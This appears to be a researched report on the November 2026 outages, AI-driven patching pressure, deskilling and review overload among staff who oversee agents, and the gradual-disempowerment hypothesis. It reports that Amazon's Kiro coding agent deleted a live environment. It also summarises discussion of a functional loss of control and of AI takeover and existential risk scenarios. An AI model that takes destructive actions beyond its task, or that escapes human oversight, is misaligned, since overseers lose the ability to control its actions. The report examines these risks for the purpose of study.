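| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November, morning | Until about 6:30 pm Eastern | Online accounts, payments and some branch services | Software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Not clear | Punctual departures; about 150 flights delayed | System fault, no detail |
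| National Security Agency (NSA) | 16 or 17 November | Not established | Parts of a classified internal network | Problems after patching |

The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) also reports an Apple outage that affected iCloud and Apple Pay. Phillips reports that Delta also had delays in Atlanta on 22 November because of trouble with its automated weight and balance calculations.

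Microsoft's failure was the largest, and it combined a common cause with a cascade. The bug was in the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as email.

1. In July Microsoft installed an update on these servers that contained a bug. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that the bug was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on machines with fewer. It did no visible harm for more than three months.
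2. On 11 November an unrelated problem took nearly 14% of the gateway capacity out of service. The rest could handle normal traffic.
3. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateways that also served email.
4. About 15 hours later, with North American demand at its peak, servers began to hit the bug and stop responding. Software redirected their traffic to healthy servers, which then hit the same bug. Barriers meant to keep a failure within one group of servers didn't hold.

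During a global Outlook outage, around 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to Columbus Post's *Microsoft Explains Global Outlook Outage* (2026). The spare servers didn't help because they had the same fault, and sending them more traffic made the outage worse.

Recovery was slow because each server had to go through five steps. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists these as taking the server out of service, restarting it, applying the fix, restarting it again and returning it to use. Microsoft also took three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. It declared the incident over at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, almost 36 hours after it began, and found no business emails permanently lost.

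Other losses were harder to recover. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, some staff went back to paper records, and urgent referrals, including those for cancer, were disrupted. Courts in several countries also had trouble. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the losses at about $7 billion. The estimate is rough, and much office work was presumably postponed rather than lost, but a loss of that size would score 67 on Apollo's scale, slightly above CrowdStrike.

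**Air traffic.** This failure was mainly a cascade inside one network. FAA head Bryan Bedford explained it to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). A technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where an attempt in October had failed. The technician didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a defect, and carried on despite configuration problems. This sent a flood of traffic through a backup copper line. Older equipment on the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, which disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres.

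MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's statement that the work in Arkansas also appeared to trigger problems in Amarillo, Texas, where staff had replaced equipment three weeks earlier. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that this doesn't explain why 68 routers of the same model had been running without such trouble. On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the contractor.

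About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and all landed safely because some radio and radar links still worked. The FAA counted roughly 12,462 cancellations that day, while the flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Neither total shows how many cancellations the ground stop caused.

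The outages reported at several US banks appear to have been mostly one outage, at Chase. Customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks saw slow transactions, but a Chase spokesperson said this happened only when the other account was at Chase, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. The other banks that commented said their own systems weren't directly affected. Many reports of trouble elsewhere came from Downdetector, where users log complaints that nobody verifies, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*. Customers whose transfers fail can't see which bank is at fault, so their complaints make a failure at one large bank look like failures at several.

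The NSA described a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance and said its critical work continued. Reuters couldn't establish how long the degradation lasted or how far it extended (*Classified US national security communications network hit by outage*).

In all these cases, people noticed the outage quickly because something they needed stopped working, but the underlying fault could be much older. Microsoft's bug had been in place since July, so the company had months to find it and then less than two hours before most of the gateways failed.

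### What officials said, and what remains unproven

Bank executives and NSA officials told Congress that organisations were rushing to fix security flaws found by AI, and that some of the fixes broke their systems, according to a *Washington Sun* report described in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). AI models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit until somebody installs a patch. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could take. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. The title of Tangermann's article overstates AI's role, because in this account people broke the systems while fixing flaws that AI had found.

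Officials gave inconsistent public accounts. On 16 November Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. He was repeating an unnamed industry contact's theory that programs which write and repair code could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview he called the incidents "all individually unrelated" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). Two days later he told a House committee that nothing indicated a connection.

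Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told the same hearing that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes". The day before, he had tied the NSA's trouble to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. But CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* reports that when Representative Dan Goldman asked him repeatedly whether internal upgrades had caused it, he said only that there was no sign of outside interference and described maintenance in general terms. On 22 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the JPMorgan problem to a sore arm after a vaccination, which implies that patching caused it.

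Several links in the explanation are missing:

- Chase has confirmed a software bug but hasn't said that a security patch introduced it. An FBI official traced the outage to a software release that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, and a release can contain many things besides security fixes.
- It isn't known whether AI found the PHP flaw. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relays a report by The Record that leaves this open.
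- The published accounts of the two largest failures don't fit. Microsoft's bug came from an update that it had rolled out over several weeks in the summer, and the company denied any connection with AI. The FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper line.
- Nobody has published a count showing that outages have become more common per patch, or more common at all.

The pressure to patch is better documented. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026). Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known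 to have exploited 1,363. That suggests many rushed fixes weren't urgent, but some attacks never become known, and a bank can't tell in advance which fixes are urgent.

Clayton's claim that the outages were separate is compatible with the claim that patching caused them, because a common cause can be a pressure that raises everyone's risk at the same time as well as a single faulty product. Suppose a rush of patches lifts the monthly failure rate of the twenty organisations from 1% to 5%, with each failure due to a separate mistake. The chance that four or more fail in the same month rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 63, but the chance that ten or more fail is still only about 1 in 100 million. Shared pressure could therefore easily produce a bad week with a handful of unrelated faults, but it couldn't plausibly make as many organisations fail at once as CrowdStrike's update did.

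This makes the patching theory plausible but doesn't prove it. Coincidence is also a serious possibility, particularly since reporters and the public were looking for more outages after the first two. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid or had fully investigated. He may be right about the investigations, since the bank regulator still planned a detailed review of the Chase outage even though its head had already called it an isolated incident.

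### Whether a deployed agent has caused an outage

The documented outages caused by deployed agents have been fairly small. No public evidence shows that an agent caused any of the November 2026 failures. Microsoft specifically ruled out AI agents, and according to the FAA, the chain of events began with a human technician.

PocketOS is the clearest case. Its car-rental customers lost their records for a weekend, and because several businesses depended on that one supplier, it was also a correlated failure on a very small scale.

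The 13-hour AWS outage mentioned earlier is a larger but disputed case. Four people told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused it in December 2025 by deleting a live environment that engineers had let it change. Amazon calls this "user error" and blames access controls that gave the engineer involved wider permissions than expected, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China. An AWS employee described a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon says that outage didn't affect a customer-facing service.

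Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same things. But it later made peer review compulsory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw more to fix than one engineer's settings.

The AWS outage stayed small because the agent had limited access. CrowdStrike's update went to millions of machines through a channel built to deliver changes quickly. An agent with permission to release updates through such a channel could do similar damage with one bad file, and a correct diagnosis minutes later wouldn't restore the machines. It isn't publicly known whether any supplier of that size lets an agent release updates without a person's approval.

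## How staff lose the skill and time to check agents: harm over months and years

Human approval protects a system only if the reviewer can recognise a bad update and has time to look at it. Staff can lose both the skill and the time while an agent works well, through automation bias, deskilling, review overload, and the departure of people who know how to do the work by hand. These processes don't trigger alarms, so an organisation may not discover the loss until the agent fails. Recovery is also slow, since training a fraud analyst takes longer than restoring a database, which engineers can sometimes do overnight.

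Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems degrades the abilities people need to oversee them. Their position paper mostly gathers earlier research on automation and AI, so it gives reasons to look for the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can begin the day an agent is deployed, before anyone has lost any skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of resulting error, overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it and acting on the system's wrong advice. If an agent classes a payment as normal, a fraud analyst can agree with one click, but disagreeing means opening the customer's history and writing down a reason. A tired analyst will therefore tend to agree.

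In some experiments, people's accuracy has depended heavily on whether the AI's suggestion was correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists saw AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did even worse when it was wrong.

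Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, according to the review, though that figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. Professionals given wrong advice were less accurate than people working without advice. The review also reports that attaching an explanation to the advice doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

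Automation bias isn't inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its assessments. The trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

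In all of these cases, a person received advice and then decided. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (INFORMS, 2026), an opinion piece, points out that organisations adopt agents to remove the reviewer between recommendation and action. The results therefore apply best to agents that need approval for each step, and provide little evidence about agents that act before anyone reviews their decisions. In experiments like the one with the radiologists, the researchers also choose how many suggestions will be wrong. A bank's agent might be wrong once in 500 cases, and people are probably worse at noticing such rare errors.

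An organisation can measure automation bias by slipping cases with known wrong answers into the reviewers' normal queue and counting how many they catch. The approval rate by itself is much less useful, because reviewers who approve 99% of an agent's decisions may be careless or may have an excellent agent. How managers judge reviewers also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people's careers should not suffer if they slow down the work by overriding a system.

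### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by people who no longer practise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. Machines take over the routine work and leave the exceptional cases to people, who then get less of the practice they need to handle those cases.

The most direct evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during an examination. Once they had it, the centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the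 three months after. Nineteen endoscopists, who averaged 27.6 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out these 1,443 examinations.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The harm to patients is less clear, because the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed. The doctors may have missed mostly less serious growths.

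A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre, 2025). Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they had got used to the software's help. If so, they could presumably recover much faster than someone who had forgotten how to do the job.

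A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
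|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. The trial doesn't rule out deskilling, though, because the experienced group's confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to depend on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better on later quality measures, but the study included only six people.

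The endoscopy evidence is mixed, and it doesn't involve agents. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and looks at every image, but a claims officer whose agent decides the claims may stop deciding them altogether. The officer could then lose more skill over several years than these studies could detect in months, though this is an inference from how the jobs differ.

An organisation could detect deskilling by having each person handle a sample of cases without the agent every few months and comparing their speed and accuracy with a baseline. It would have to record that baseline before introducing the agent.

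### Review overload

Review overload happens when agents produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose a benefits office has one reviewer, who works 480 minutes a day and must approve 400 agent decisions. That leaves 72 seconds for each decision, or 63 seconds if the reviewer spends an hour on lunch and meetings.

If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can do at most 80 in an eight-hour day without breaks, and the other 320 of the day's 400 decisions go through with no real check. Say 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, which is eight a day. If the reviewer picks the 80 at random, they will include 1.6 of the errors on average. The other 6.4 get through, or 1,600 over a year of 250 working days. If the office then doubles the agent's caseload without hiring anyone, the reviewer still sees only 1.6 errors a day, while 14.4 get through.

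*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this problem at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

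The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. Several things happened to review:

- The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
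- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also grew. If the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its starting level, the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

Quality didn't obviously drop. Reversals, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before, and their share of a developer's work didn't rise after that developer started using AI. Much of the human review may never have been necessary. Alternatively, reversals may be a poor measure of quality, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting them misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The Microsoft bug behind the November 2026 outage did no visible harm for more than three months, so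 a count of early reversals could easily have missed it.

The study covers one company that was keen on AI and put no limit on its developers' use of the tools. Reviewers of medical or payment decisions may behave differently, and some of the reviewers in the study may have read the work carefully before approving it without comment. The researchers also couldn't assign AI use at random, so they can't tell exactly how much of the extra output AI caused, but the reviewers' workload grew either way.

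*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides similar evidence from the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects. The human review rate for changes with no sign of AI use stayed at about 80%, while the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so their work already got less review than average.

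In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed developers said they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common. Developers quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said strained attention led to shallow or missed reviews. These are the developers' own impressions, but they fit the changes measured at the software company.

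Review overload is probably the easiest of the four processes to detect, because software already records most of the evidence. An organisation can track the time spent on each decision, the backlog, and the share of decisions that reviewers question or change. It should worry if volume doubles and time per decision halves while the approval rate stays the same. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

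### The departure of people who know the manual work

Even a well-rested reviewer with plenty of time can't do much if nobody remembers how the job was done before the agent. Suppose a water company has 40 planners who schedule pump repairs by hand, and an agent takes over. If 15% of the remaining original planners leave each year, about 18 are left after five years (40 × 0.85⁵) and about eight after ten.

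Everyone hired since has worked only with the agent. The 18 who remain haven't planned a repair by hand for five years, so the 44% overstates how much knowledge the company has kept. Long-serving staff may leave more slowly than new recruits, but turnover could also be much faster if the company cuts planning jobs because it has an agent.

Knowledge that only a few people hold is at greater risk. If only three planners know how to run an old pumping station during a flood, and each leaves independently at the same 15% annual rate, there is a 17% chance that all three will have left within five years and a 52% chance within ten. The company may have a manual, but manuals tend to leave out what everybody knew at the time of writing, such as which valve sticks.

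AI developers could lose their understanding of their own systems in a similar way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined one of Google DeepMind's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Among the routes to severe harm that they identified is a gradual one that needs no misbehaviour by the AI:

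1. Teams use AI for low-risk jobs such as writing tests and documentation.
2. The AI does these well, so the teams give it more autonomy and check it less.
3. It takes over work that senior engineers used to do, at first under supervision.
4. Eventually it writes most of the new software, or runs large parts of the research that produces the next model.

By the last stage, people may no longer understand the software well enough to notice a fault or know how to intervene. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call this a functional loss of control. They argue that it could happen even if the model does exactly what its developers intend, and consider it highly plausible where oversight is weak. Their account comes from a review by six people who had limited contact with DeepMind, and it isn't evidence that the company has gone through these stages. But the second step is a natural response to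 good results, so it is hard for a manager to say when the checking became inadequate.

An organisation could track this loss by listing the tasks its agents perform and counting the people who have done each one by hand in the past year. A headcount or a list of job titles would be misleading, because the water company could employ 40 planners throughout while fewer of them did the tasks by hand.

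### Robodebt and Horizon

When staff can't tell that a system is wrong, the people it harms may be the first to notice. Two scandals show how long an organisation can dismiss their complaints. In both, officials trusted a computer's figures over the people who disputed them, although neither involved AI agents and lost skill wasn't the main cause of either.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran on a large scale from 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared their reported fortnightly earnings with their annual income in tax records. If someone didn't supply payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in half a year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so the software would calculate a debt she didn't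 owe.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. The automated scheme could start that many cases in a week and left people to disprove their debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging method had no proper legal basis. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal overturned individual debts for the same reason, but the government neither appealed those decisions nor changed the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. The court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

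The UK Post Office began installing **Horizon**, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, make up the shortfalls, and told many of them that nobody else had reported such problems. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself had prosecuted most of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters had little access to the data that might have provided that evidence.

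The magazine Computer Weekly published several sub-postmasters' accounts in 2009. The Post Office stopped prosecuting in 2015 but continued to defend Horizon until December 2019, when 555 sub-postmasters won a High Court ruling that the system's faults could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in May 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation and that at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

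People inside both organisations had evidence that something was wrong years before the organisations accepted it. Much of the delay was therefore in containment, and faster detection alone wouldn't have solved either problem. The complaints also arrived one at a time, so each looked like an exception until the litigation put hundreds of similar cases side by side. An organisation that uses agents could make the same comparison itself by tracking how often appeals succeed and whether the successful ones have anything in common.

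Two notorious cases can't show how often automated decisions go wrong in this way. Both systems also followed fixed rules, so a lawyer could find the flaw in Robodebt's averaging by reading how it worked. An AI agent's mistake might be harder to prove because its decisions can vary.

### Whether delegation improves decisions

There is a good case for letting machines decide more. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that a large body of research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 has shown statistical prediction outperforming human judgement in some domains. He thinks people should take advantage of this, but worries that competition could eventually push them out of decisions entirely. The argument deserves weight here because clerks and doctors make many errors without AI.

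Medicine offers some of the best evidence. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised by 8.1 percentage points the share of colonoscopies in which doctors detected an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues point out that more recent studies in ordinary practice cast doubt on the size of that benefit, but their own trial found a clear improvement among inexperienced doctors while the AI was on.

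In some cases the AI does better alone than with a person. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so having a doctor supervise it on those cases would have made the results worse.

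Written cases are easier for a model than real patients, because somebody has already gathered the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which information arrived in stages and AI help modestly improved doctors' performance. So the benefit seems to depend on the task and on how people and AI divide it. But if reviewers approve almost everything and sometimes overrule a correct decision, an organisation may be better off letting the agent decide and having those people investigate complaints instead.

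### Better averages and worse emergencies

Delegation can improve average results while leaving an organisation less able to cope when the system fails. As a rough illustration from the colonoscopy figures, suppose the AI adds 8.1 points when it is on, and the Polish fall of 6.0 points was real and entirely due to the AI. A clinic that used to find adenomas in 28.4% of patients would now find them in 36.5% with the AI and 22.4% without it. Its average would be higher than before if the AI was off for less than 57% of examinations (8.1 ÷ 14.1). Even on this pessimistic reading of the Polish study, a clinic with reliable software should probably use it.

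However, the average does not show how the harm is distributed. In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, staff make 100 harmful dosing errors a year, and a computer failure once every ten years causes 50 more. The pharmacy then adopts an agent that cuts routine errors to 40 a year, but the pharmacists get out of practice, and the next computer failure causes 500 extra errors.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
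|---|---|---|
| Errors in a normal year | 100 | 40 |
| Errors in a year with a computer failure | 150 | 540 |
| Average per year over ten years | 105 | 90 |

The agent prevents 150 errors over the decade, which seems to justify adopting it, but the worst year is 3.6 times as bad as it used to be. For the first nine years, the pharmacy sees only the improvement. If failures came every five years instead of every ten, the average would also be worse, at 140 errors a year with the agent compared with 110 without it. A manager who has never seen a failure can't tell whether to expect one every five years or every ten.

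The calculation also assumes that everyone knows when the agent has failed. If the agent keeps running but gives wrong answers, the pharmacists have to notice the errors before they can take over, and they are less likely to notice if they are out of practice. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that they might even do worse than they would with no agent.

The harm from a weaker fallback depends largely on whether the work can wait. A clinic can postpone most routine colonoscopies until the software is back. A grid operator facing a blackout may have only minutes to act, and can't borrow experienced staff from a neighbouring company that has just lost the same agent. Practice drills could preserve some of the skill, but they use staff time that the agent was meant to save.

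## Whether gradual delegation could permanently end human influence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that step-by-step delegation to AI could permanently end human influence over a society's institutions, by making the delegation impossible to reverse across the whole society. Pharmacists who have forgotten how to check doses, for example, can retrain as long as somebody can still teach them and the hospital wants them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard argument for the hypothesis. Unlike in a sudden loss of control, no AI system has to attack anyone or seek power, and each step can look like good management.

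### The argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims about the economy, culture and the state. They boil down to this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, money and consent.
2. AI will increasingly do that work better or more cheaply, so institutions will need people less.
3. Competition rewards organisations that delegate to AI and pushes out those that don't.
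4. Influence that people lose in one domain weakens their influence in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, for example, much as the tobacco industry did for decades.
5. The process also weakens the means that people would use to reverse it.

Conclusion: people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or shape what happens to them, even if nobody intends this.

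Most of the argument rests on the first premise. People steer institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions can't work without human labour and thought. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people both as staff and as customers. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to listen to them less.

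Norway is an exception, as it has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. Pensioners are another, as they do little paid work but do vote, and many countries spend heavily on them. So usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people, and the argument depends on how much of their protection comes from it. In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says that most of it does. Neither the post's summary nor the paper measures this.

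The conclusion has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking say in what the economy and the state do. In the stronger one, absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction, but that requires much more to go wrong than relative disempowerment does.

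### One tax office, step by step

Imagine a national tax office with 20,000 staff that collects £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from households and the rest from companies.

1. At first the office needs the public's cooperation. If households that owe a tenth of the £70 billion refused to pay, it would lose £7 billion. It also needs its inspectors, who can object to an unlawful order or refuse to carry it out.
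2. Agents take over audits and correspondence. They make fewer mistakes than the clerks did, refunds arrive faster, and the staff shrinks to 2,000.
3. A neighbouring country stops using people to review appeals and halves its costs. The finance minister has to explain why her office is so expensive, and she copies the neighbour.
4. AI replaces workers elsewhere too, so wages shrink and the companies that own the AI pay most of the tax. Households now contribute £20 billion of the £100 billion. The same refusal would cost £2 billion, and agents can quickly find the people who refuse.
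5. Parliament uses the companies' taxes to support people without work. This is humane, but citizens now depend on the state for their income while the state depends less on them. The biggest taxpayers also supply the office's agents and lobby on the next tax law, which agents help to draft and few people can follow.
6. A new government wins an election on a promise to give appeals back to human inspectors. It has the votes, but it has hardly any inspectors left.

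The agents did what the office asked throughout, and nobody lost the right to vote. Step 4 is the weak point in the story because one office can't bring it about. If most people still earned wages, a tax office could automate almost all its work and still need the public to pay taxes. The argument therefore depends on what happens to the whole economy, and a single department's choices are poor evidence for or against it.

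### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a possible outcome in which humanity dies out or its prospects decline beyond recovery. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to such an outcome. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and large. The usual example is a superintelligent system that seizes all the resources it can find to make paperclips. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

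Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, hacking, surveillance and job losses have weakened trust and stability. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, and regional conflicts grow into wars that governments are too weak to contain.

Gradual disempowerment also builds up slowly, but it doesn't need a trigger or a collapse. The tax office keeps running without a crisis, so a regulator who watches only for crises would miss the change. A regulator could also miss the fragility that worries Kasirzadeh by watching only for a decline in human influence.

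The accumulated risk from many small decisions can be hard to spot. Suppose 20 hospitals in a region share one records system. When it fails, hospitals that can still work on paper take patients from those that can't, and the region copes as long as at least 12 hospitals can work on paper. Each year, one hospital drops its paper procedures to save money. After eight years, 12 hospitals still have them, and the region would get through a failure. After nine years it wouldn't, although the ninth hospital's decision was no more careless than the first's. If the records system works throughout, no incident will reveal the risk, so the region would have to track how many hospitals can still work on paper.

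Kasirzadeh similarly recommends that regulators have central oversight of the most advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe, and many sector-level monitors that share data to catch an accumulative one. She doesn't say where the thresholds lie, and nobody seems to know. The threshold of 12 in the hospital example is an assumption, but researchers would have to estimate the threshold for a real society without being able to test when it would collapse.

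Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of the economy that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Complexity is a doubtful measure, since tax codes became very complex long before AI. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that slow harms escape notice because they involve no striking event, they have many possible causes, and researchers must first decide what to measure, over what period and against what baseline. The problem may be worse in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

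Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her accumulative hypothesis. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered from COVID-19, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are permanent. The second objection is that the model is too complex to predict anything. She considers the complexity a strength because it is realistic, and calls for computer simulations to test the idea. Until someone runs them, the hypothesis gives regulators a reason to monitor more things, but they can't use it to decide when to act.

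### Whether the worst outcome needs misaligned AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, is the most detailed critique. It argues that the convincing scenarios of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. It also argues that if AI systems are truthful and work for their users, presidents and chief executives will learn early enough that they are about to lose control, and will have every reason to prevent it. Its rough guess is that everyone being disempowered even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

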